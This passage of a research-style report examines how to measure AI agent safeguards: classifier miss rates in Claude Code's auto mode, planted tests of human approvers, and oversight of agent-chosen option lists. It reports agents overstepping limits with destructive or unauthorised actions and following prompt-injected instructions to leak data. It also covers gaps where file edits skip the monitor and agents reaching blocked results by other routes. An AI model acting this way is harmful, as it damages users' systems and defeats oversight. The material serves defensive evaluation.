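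The two studies also define a miss differently. Anthropic counted actions that a person had refused or flagged. The stress test counted any allowed action that touched a target outside the authorised set, whether or not a user would have objected, and one session could include several misses. Whether an allowed command is a miss can also depend on whether the user asked for it. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, auto mode blocked some calls when the system prompt told the agent to make them, but allowed every call when the same instruction came from the user. An evaluator who counts all destructive commands as harmful would record misses where the classifier was following its policy.

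Auto mode never checked 93 of the 253 actions (36.8 per cent) because they were edits to project files, which it exempts from the classifier. Version control can undo such edits to source code, but it works less well when a project file holds the live state of a system, because an ordinary edit can then have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have checked. The agent used the tool that was available and wasn't trying to evade the classifier. With c = 91/142 and m = 64/91, the formula gives 0.36 + 0.45 = 0.81.

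The coverage gap explains only part of the result, because the classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the harmful actions it did check. The 36.8 per cent figure should not be applied to offices, because it depends on simulated systems that kept their state in project files and sometimes lacked the command the agent expected.

The labels are less reliable than the paper suggests. Claude Opus judged all 253 actions, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Ji and colleagues report that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6 per cent. But if people would dispute the same share of all the labels, 12 per cent, then about 30 are in doubt. Even so, the miss rate would fall from 81 per cent to anywhere near 17 per cent only if the errors were heavily skewed in one direction.

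Anthropic has since changed the classifier so that it blocks sending private data outside even when the user asks, checks whether a code repository is public before the agent uploads to it, and looks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. These changes should improve decisions about actions that reach the classifier, but they don't extend its checks to edits inside the project. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested version 2.1.288 and confirms that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skip the classifier. More people now depend on auto mode, which by 12 November 2026 was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Neither the 17 nor the 81 per cent figure describes the current version, so an organisation that uses it needs its own measurement.

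### Why most blocks can be false

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000,000 actions and an assumed 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are harmful. At the launch error rates, the layer blocks 830 of the harmful actions and misses 170. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 999,000 legitimate actions, or 3,996. About 83 per cent of its 4,826 blocks are therefore false.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false block rate, then

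share of blocks that are false = (1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + p(1 − m)]

If 1 per cent of actions were harmful, false blocks would fall to about 32 per cent of the same layer's blocks. When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be false even if the classifier is good, so a team may wrongly conclude that it is bad. A benchmark in which over half the actions are harmful, like the stress test, won't reveal this problem.

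Reviewers who label 500 blocked actions should find more than 400 false blocks. Misses are much harder to find because only about one in 5,850 of the 995,174 allowed actions is a miss. A random sample of 10,000 allowed actions would contain 1.7 misses on average, with an 18 per cent chance of containing none. To find 52 misses, the number of cases in Anthropic's whole test set, reviewers would need to label about 304,000 allowed actions.

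### Sampling by risk

The remedy is to sample more heavily where misses are likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling. Auto mode's first stage already provides a crude risk score, since it flags 8.5 per cent of legitimate actions and 93.4 per cent of harmful ones for the second stage to reconsider. In the example, 104 of the 170 misses would be among the 81,023 actions that the first stage flagged and the second allowed, or about one in 780. The other 66 would be among the 914,151 actions that the first stage did not flag.

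A better score would also use facts such as whether the action is reversible, whether the user named the target, and whether other people share that target. The evaluator divides the allowed actions into groups (strata) by score and draws a random sample from each. Suppose a score divides the actions as follows.

| Risk group | Allowed actions | True misses | Actions labelled | Misses expected in sample | Weight |
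|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 130 | 2,000 | 26 | 5 |
| Medium | 100,000 | 35 | 4,000 | 1.4 | 25 |
| Low | 885,174 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.02 | 221 |

The weight is the number of actions in the group divided by the number labelled. Each miss in the high-risk sample stands for five, because reviewers labelled a fifth of that group. The estimated total is

M = Σ Nₕ × kₕ / nₕ

where, for each group h, N is its number of allowed actions, n the number labelled and k the number of misses found. If reviewers find 26, 1 and 0, the estimate is 130 + 25 + 0 = 155. Without the weights, 27 misses in 10,000 labels would suggest about 2,700 misses in the whole log.

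For the same 10,000 labels, the typical error falls from about 130 misses with simple random sampling to about 50. The remaining uncertainty about rare misses is in the low-risk group, where a single miss would add 221 to the estimate. Even if reviewers find none in 4,000 labels, the group could still contain up to about 660, at 95 per cent confidence. Reviewers can't skip the group, because they would then never discover that the score was wrong. It makes sense to add evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as restored backups and users' complaints. Anthropic's later comparison included only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, so it can't provide an overall miss rate.

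The miss rate is the estimated number of misses divided by the sum of that number and the number of correct blocks, which comes from the labelled blocks. With 155 estimated misses and 830 correct blocks, the miss rate is about 16 per cent. Actions in the same session tend to be similar, so the evaluator should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole sessions. Ji and colleagues similarly resampled whole prompts.

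### Replaying the same action under several policies

When two versions of a layer are each tested with a live agent, the agent may propose deleting orders_old in one run and renaming it in the other. The results then differ even if both versions would have made the same decision about the same action. Paired replay avoids this by recording one proposed action and submitting it to each version, restoring the system to the same starting state each time.

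Hagverdiyev tested five small language models working with files, calendars, mail and payments. Each model read text containing a planted instruction and then chose its next step. Hagverdiyev submitted that step under four kinds of authorisation: a broad credential that permitted almost anything, and three narrow ones that covered only the actions and resources the task needed. Of the 2,054 actions the models chose outside the task, 1,649 succeeded under the broad credential and none succeeded under any of the narrow ones.

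Hagverdiyev calls the choice of such an action "compromise" and its execution "harmful execution". Of the 2,054 such actions the models chose, 405 failed even with the broad credential, so they count neither as harm done nor as harm prevented by the narrow credentials. The narrow credentials refused all 2,054 and so prevented 1,649 harmful executions in this experiment, but they did nothing to stop the models from choosing these actions.

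Even blocking an unauthorised action may prevent little if the agent reaches the same result by another route. In the stress test, auto mode blocked 27 unauthorised actions but raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7 to 32.8 per cent. The difference is four tasks out of 128, with one run each, so it could easily be due to chance.

Replay is valid only up to the point where the policies disagree. After a refusal, the agent sees something different and may act differently, so Hagverdiyev analyses recovery separately. After refusals under one of the narrow credentials, Mistral 7B continued safely in 83 of 154 cases and Qwen3 4B in all 113. Continuing safely meant taking an authorised next step or deciding to use no tool, and did not require finishing the task. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, runs with and without a gate are likewise comparable only until the first block.

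Paired replay can also show differences in false blocks between policies that look equally safe. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when data changes after an agent reads it but before it acts. At the shop, a new note on orders_old wouldn't affect whether the agent may delete the table, but accounts marking it as needed would. The study ran identical proposals under several guards on a PostgreSQL database, and the following guards all recorded zero unsafe writes under the benchmark's declared conditions.

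| Guard | What makes it block | False blocks after harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global epoch | Any change anywhere | 100% |
| Version check | Any change to the record | 80% |
| Predicate check | A change to a listed safety condition | 0% |

A test that measured only unsafe writes would have rated the three equally. The predicate check depends on a complete list of conditions, though. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards from outside the list, and the check let all five through.

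An organisation can replay its own logs in the same way. The evaluator runs a proposed version in shadow mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them, and compares them with the current version's decisions. An action that both versions allow cannot change the difference in misses between them, so reviewers need to label only the actions on which the versions disagree, which may be a few hundred out of a million.

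Pairing doesn't always make estimates more precise. If X and Y are the harmful outcomes under two policies, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Pairing helps when the same proposals tend to get through both policies, because the covariance is then positive. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the narrow credentials allowed no harm, so Y was always zero. The covariance was therefore zero, and fresh samples worked just as well.

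### What the layer costs its users

Delay is the easiest drawback to measure. In Hagverdiyev's test, the median request took about 2 milliseconds with the broad credential and 14 to 24 milliseconds when an external policy program made the decision. Zheng and colleagues' predicate check took 0.19 milliseconds. Classifiers that reason in text are slower, so Anthropic uses its slower second stage only on actions the first stage has flagged. An evaluator should report the median and the slowest 5 per cent for each kind of action, and the total delay per session. An average would hide a long wait if most actions skip the slow check.

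The escalation rate is the share of actions or sessions that the layer refers to a person. Blocks need a separate count, because Claude Code lets the agent try other routes before it asks for help. Neither count alone shows that the layer is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session of 26 checked actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false block even if the agent does nothing wrong. Someone would have to label Gusto's blocks to find out whether they were correct.

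After a false block, an agent often needs only one retry, and Anthropic says Claude usually finds another way. But an agent that repeats a blocked command produces several false blocks from one mistake, so it is better to report both blocked actions and interrupted tasks. Some false blocks also recur. In the case study of 118 failures, a filter stopped a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same fault appeared again weeks later.

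*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) proposes a check for this kind of failure. Before changing a guardrail, its developers list lawful requests, such as routine refunds, that every new version must still allow. A version that stops allowing any of them fails the check, even if it blocks more attacks. The study also counts cases in which the guardrail returns no usable decision, because these require fixing the interface rather than changing the policy. In one run, a version that always returned a usable decision failed on six cases that had succeeded earlier, which an overall accuracy score could have hidden.

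## Testing whether people catch harmful actions they are asked to approve

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but an approval rate can't show it. If one prompt in 1,000 proposes something harmful, a reviewer who reads everything and never errs approves 99.9 per cent of prompts. Someone who reads nothing and refuses 3 per cent at random has a lower approval rate, 97 per cent, but only a 3 per cent chance of catching a harmful prompt.

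A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people reviewing code that agents had written. As their approvals rose, they wrote 28 per cent fewer comments on the code. They may have had too much to review, stopped looking closely (habituation), or learned that the agent was reliable. The study favours habituation because, it argues, people who merely trusted the agent more would inspect its work as closely as before. This argument is weak, since people also check a colleague's work less when they have good reason to trust that colleague. The organisation needs to know whether these reviewers would still catch a bad change, and it can find out by showing them one.

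### How a planted test works

The evaluator writes an approval request that any competent reviewer should refuse, such as a command to delete the shop's live orders table during a routine clean-up. During an ordinary session, the software shows it in place of the agent's next request and records the reviewer's answer.

People need to agree that the planted action is harmful, because if colleagues would disagree about it, someone who approves it hasn't clearly failed. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions by risk, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evaluator should therefore have several people label each candidate action and keep only those they all reject. However, this leaves the easy cases, and reviewers will probably do worse on subtle ones.

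Five measures are useful:

- Catch rate = planted actions refused ÷ planted actions shown
- False alarm rate = harmless actions refused ÷ harmless actions shown
- Decision time, from the appearance of the prompt to the answer
- Workload, usually from the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which asks people how demanding the task was
- Change over a session, comparing the other measures after 5, 20 or 50 prompts

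A planted test covers only people who still receive prompts, and many have switched them off. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval. An evaluator should report the share of sessions without prompts alongside the catch rate.

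### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

A reviewer can catch more harmful actions simply by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory separates this from a real ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. It assumes that each prompt gives the reviewer some impression of danger, stronger on average for harmful actions but with overlap, and that the reviewer refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold. Then

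d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the catch rate, F the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of action apart. The criterion, c, measures how much it takes to make the reviewer refuse, so a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse.

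| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| B | 80% | 11% | 2.07 | 0.19 |
| C | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |

B catches more harmful actions than A, but only by refusing more readily. C is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A manager could probably turn A into B by asking for more caution, but to turn B into C, the organisation would have to give the reviewer better information, more time or more training.

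### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the decisions auto mode's classifier made on the same commands.

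The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent (95 per cent interval about 12 to 16). The classifier blocked 937, or 89.0 per cent. Anthropic reports that only the classifier caught 800 of the commands and only the testers caught 6. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
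| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command is stopped when either the tester or the classifier refuses it, the two together catch 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding the tester raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points over the classifier alone. Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

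The table is more worrying for layers that ask a person about suspicious actions, because the person can overrule the classifier when it is right. If reviewers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, as the testers did, the catch rate would fall from 89 to 13 per cent. People might do much better with a warning on the prompt and fewer prompts to answer, but the experiment did not test this.

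Testers also caught fewer of the planted commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Unless the vendor chose each command's position at random, the late group may contain more testers who click quickly.

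Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless prompts (the false alarm rate), so the decline has two possible explanations. If that rate fell from 3 to 0.5 per cent over the session, d′ was 0.93 at both the start and the end, and the testers had only become less willing to refuse. If the rate stayed at 3 per cent, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and by the end the testers could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. Reminding people to be careful might help in the first case, but in the second they would need shorter sessions or clearer prompts.

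It is also unclear how well the result applies to ordinary developers. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being watched. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Still, a catch rate of 14 per cent is so low that correcting for moderate bias would not make per-action approval look like a dependable safeguard.

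Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and people using the two modes may have been doing different work.

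### When people write the rules in advance

One way to spare people repeated prompts is to let them set permissions once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. The user's requests required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those requests. Yan preregistered the outcomes and main analyses before collecting the data.

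One group approved or refused every action. A second group answered prompts only for actions a model had escalated. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
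| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 per cent interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because writing them took time.

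The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put off the decision until the agent acted. They then approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. Some of this gap is a selection effect, since people who had chosen "never" no longer saw those prompts. But the rule-writers blocked less overreach even counting the automatic blocks. Yan's data can't show why, though perhaps the rule-writers assumed that the rules were already protecting them.

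In the group with the model, the model escalated all seven overreaching actions, but participants then approved 46 per cent of them. A test of the governance layer alone would have recorded a perfect score.

Overreach isn't always harmful. Most participants in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of it. But in 24 of 56 cases, people in the rules group approved a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, which is harder to excuse. Yan also recruited extra people only for the rules group, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original randomised sample, the gap with per-action approval was 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruits did not create the result.

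### Checking finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had a finished piece of work and time to examine it. The 36 participants were given six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that automatic checks exposed, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

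Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first results. In 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an evaluator can't replace planted tests with a survey. Time was more informative than confidence, as people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not.

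Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a nonzero balance. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks and recognised the defect in 30 of those. Many reviewers who missed the defect would therefore look thorough in a log that counts clicks, test runs or questions to the agent.

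A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible fault, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Results depended heavily on how difficult the defects were. Participants resolved 8 per cent of the silent defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. An evaluator who plants easy items in January and hard ones in June will therefore record a decline in performance even if the reviewers haven't changed. Each period, team and interface under comparison should get the same mix of items, assigned at random.

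### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer may read a prompt carefully and still lack the facts to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found uninformative prompts in 31 of its 290 reports. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. For example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can't see the problem from the request alone.

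The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four prompt designs. The simplest had a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third also gave the user's original instruction and a full log of events. The last, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones to state what approval would do, in this case send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. Each person judged six harmful and six harmless requests. In the table, d′ and c come from applying the earlier formulas to the pooled answers.

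| Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The fuller prompts made people more accurate and more willing to refuse. At the short description's false alarm rate of 8.3 per cent, a d′ of 1.77 would give a catch rate of about 65 per cent. So roughly two-thirds of the 31-point gain in catch rate from the short description to the ledger comes from better judgement, and the rest from refusing more often.

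Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. Arranging the same facts by consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. People also took twice as long to answer the ledger as the short description, and the workload score rose from 27 to 43. Nobody could answer hundreds of such prompts a day, so a layer that uses them has to ask about far fewer actions.

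The statement of consequence is useful only if the software that writes it is right. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues found that their monitor raised an alert for 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. They recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries.

*Shall We Approve?* runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports what changed to the approver, which in this study was a language model. Each dangerous task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code inside the script it ran. When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe twins. Adding a model's prediction of the effects left that figure unchanged, but showing the observed effects cut it to 1.0 per cent. Harm in the dangerous tasks fell from 17.6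 per cent with the conversation alone to 7.8 per cent with observed effects.

The study had no human reviewers, but an evaluator could easily use safe twins in a planted test. Half the reviewers would get the dangerous version and half its twin. If both groups refused equally often, the prompt would not be giving them what they needed to tell the versions apart. Refusals of the safe twin would also show the human false alarm rate, which Anthropic's experiment lacks.

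### Rare harm and how often to plant tests

People caught many of the harmful requests in experiments where such requests were common. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's were overreach. Anthropic planted one harmful command per session, and its testers caught a far smaller share. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity caused the difference. But in visual search experiments that varied only how often targets appeared, people reliably missed a larger share of them when they were rare.

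In a simulated baggage check described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when they appear in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Training doesn't remove the problem, since studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

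*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes two features of breast screening that approval prompts often share. Targets are very rare, at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and the image stays on the screen until the examiner moves on, whereas older vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly. Searching an X-ray, whether for a knife or a cancer, is still a different task from reading a shell command.

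A shift in the criterion is one explanation, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, examine such shifts across many experiments. The mathematics shows how large the effect can be. For a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of requests that are harmful. With d′ = 2 and half the requests harmful, c is 0 and the reviewer catches 84 per cent. If 1 per cent are harmful, c rises to 2.3 and the same reviewer catches only 10 per cent. No loss of skill or effort is involved. The reviewer simply treats a miss and a needless refusal as equally bad, although the organisation may consider a deleted database far worse than a short delay. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them,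 but that rarity had a stronger influence than reward.

Reviewers may also miss rare harmful requests because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people in which targets appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of cases, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. This explanation and a stricter criterion can both be true, and false alarms help to separate them. A stricter criterion reduces both catches and false alarms, whereas a reviewer who has stopped paying attention becomes worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

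This research points to a problem with planted tests, which make harmful-looking requests more common. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and the evaluator plants one in every 100, reviewers see harmful-looking requests 11 times as often as before. They will probably become more alert, so the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

To measure ordinary performance, the evaluator should plant tests rarely, spread them over many reviewers, and withhold the results until the measurement ends. Anthropic's design of one planted command per person does this well. It also makes sense to test teams at different rates, such as one in 100 reviews and one in 500, to see whether the catch rate drops as the tests become rarer.

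An organisation might instead plant tests to keep its reviewers alert, in which case the tests should be frequent and the feedback immediate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including having people work in pairs and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. So there is better evidence for using planted tests to measure review than to improve it, and the catch rate from a training period shouldn't be used as an estimate of the ordinary one.

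### Plans and local knowledge

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that approving an agent's actions weakens the abilities needed to review them well. The same person has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's steps and judge whether they are safe, and gets less practice at the underlying work as the agent does more of it. Their evidence comes largely from research on earlier kinds of automation, but newer experiments in which reviewers caught few harmful actions are consistent with their argument. They would keep human oversight, but want interfaces and working practices that support the reviewer.

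Some evidence suggests that people review more actively when they judge a larger piece of work at once. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes the work in terms of their goal, so they may find mistakes easier to spot. They also make one decision instead of dozens.

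However, a rejection rate has the same weakness as an approval rate, because users may reject a plan in favor of another design and still overlook a dangerous step. Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent will do later. The shop's developer might accept "remove tables left by the failed import" and never learn that the agent counts orders_old among them. A planted test could compare plan review with single-action review by putting a harmful step in a plan for some reviewers and showing others the same step in its own prompt.

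Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask a person for approval while the agent works. The strongest reason to ask, which Wang and colleagues give, is that the person may know something nobody wrote down. Such local knowledge gave testers no advantage with Anthropic's planted commands, because the danger was clear from the text. A fairer test of human review would include requests that look safe to an outsider, such as deleting the orders_old table, and show them to people who know that accounts still uses it. If local knowledge is as valuable as Wang and colleagues believe, people should catch many more than six commands that the classifier allows.

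## Testing whether people can oversee the options an agent selects

If the shop's agent offers only ways of deleting tables, the developer can check each one carefully and still not notice that the list omits cheaper storage. Putting the storage option last, or mentioning its monthly cost but none of its advantages, could do similar harm. Planting a harmful command won't show whether people notice these problems, because the lists contain nothing they should refuse. The evaluator has to vary the list and see how people's choices change.

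de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz leave adversarial manipulation of the person who decides out of scope, so testing it takes separate experiments. Each experiment needs decisions whose best option is already known, either because the outcome of a past case settled it or because independent experts agree. The evaluator then gives randomly chosen reviewers different versions of the same decision.

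| What the agent controls | What differs between groups | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The best option is on the list, or another option replaces it | Share of reviewers who reject the list or ask for more |
| Order | Each option's position, set at random | Share of choices that go to each position |
| Framing | One-sided or balanced reasons for the same options | Change in the share who choose the favoured option |

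A control group sees every admissible option, in random order and with the same facts about each. If these reviewers also choose badly, the decision is hard, and the agent's selection may not be the cause.

### A ceiling on what review can achieve

For a person who must choose from the list,

P(best chosen) = P(best shown) × P(chosen if shown)

If the best option is on 70 per cent of the agent's lists, and reviewers pick it 90 per cent of the time when they see it, they choose it in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 per cent of decisions. Perfect reviewers would raise this to 70 per cent. Getting the best option onto 90 per cent of the lists, with the same reviewers, would raise it to 81 per cent. An organisation that spends its whole budget on training reviewers may therefore be working on the smaller problem.

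Hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025) show that the make-up of a list can matter a lot. Finalists chosen with the help of information from AI-run interviews had a pass rate in the last interview about 20 percentage points higher than finalists chosen by recruiters who screened résumés.

The control group provides a second benchmark. People may find the best option less often in the full set than in a short list that contains it, since long lists are harder to judge. If the control group finds the best option 60 per cent of the time, the shortlist improves on the full set only when P(best shown) is above 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 67 per cent, which the agent in the example barely exceeds.

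The ceiling disappears if reviewers can look beyond the list. Write s for the chance that the best option is shown, q for the chance that a reviewer then chooses it, and r for the chance that the reviewer finds it when it is missing. Then

P(best chosen) = s × q + (1 − s) × r

With r = 0.3, the overall success rate in the earlier example rises from 0.63 to 0.72. A field evaluation should estimate all three quantities, because the overall rate alone doesn't show which one to improve.

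### Withholding the best option

To measure r, the evaluator replaces the best option in some lists with another plausible one, so that the length of the list doesn't reveal the omission. Reviewers need an easy way to answer "none of these" or "show me more", and the evaluator must also count how often they give one of these answers when the best option is present. If 20 per cent do so in both cases, they are not detecting the omission. Rates of 50 per cent when the best option is missing and 10 per cent when it is present would show that they often notice.

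Medicine offers a close parallel. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, gave 22 doctors 16 written cases based on real patients. Half the doctors also saw an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case. The researchers chose the cases so that eight of the 16 lists lacked the correct diagnosis. The doctors had two minutes per case and could write down any three diagnoses, on the list or not.

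| | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing | 30.7% | 38.6% |

Doctors who saw the AI's list did 53 points worse when the right diagnosis was missing from it. But doctors who never saw a list did 34 points worse on the same cases, so most of the gap arose because the AI had missed the harder diagnoses. An evaluator who only compares lists that include the right option with lists that omit it will blame the omission for failures that would have happened anyway. Removing the right option at random from otherwise identical lists avoids this.

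Compared with the control group, the list seems to have raised accuracy by 11 points when it contained the right diagnosis and lowered it by 8 when it didn't. If these figures are accurate, the list improves accuracy overall when it contains the right diagnosis more than about 41 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant, though, so the true break-even point could be far from 41 per cent. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups, at about 57 and 56 per cent.

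*Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* gives a value for P(best shown) in ordinary clinical use. AI Monshin, a system that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses, included the correct one in its top ten for only 50 per cent of the patients studied. The system's omissions didn't clearly harm the doctors' work. Diagnostic errors were twice as common when the list contained the correct diagnosis, but the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors met their patients, so they had plenty of evidence besides the list. A manager who knows a problem only through an agent's summary would probably find it harder to notice what is missing.

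### When people can look beyond the list

Letting reviewers reject the list can make their decisions worse, even though it seems an obvious safeguard. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories with the help of shortlists. The strict version required them to pick a category from the list, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and name any category. People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of useful settings.

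*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains this by counting cases under free choice. There were more cases where the list contained the right answer and the person got it wrong than cases where the list lacked the right answer and the person found it.

These shortlists had a known chance of containing the right answer, which an agent's shortlist usually lacks. The software gave each category a score of one minus the classifier's confidence in it, and listed every category whose score was below a cut-off. It used 120 images with known answers to set the cut-off so that new lists would contain the right category at roughly a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent. This works only if new images resemble those 120, and it assumes that nothing in the process is trying to hide an answer.

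Whether free choice is worthwhile therefore depends on s. Suppose free choice lowers q from 0.90 to 0.87, because people sometimes abandon a good list, and suppose r is 0.3.

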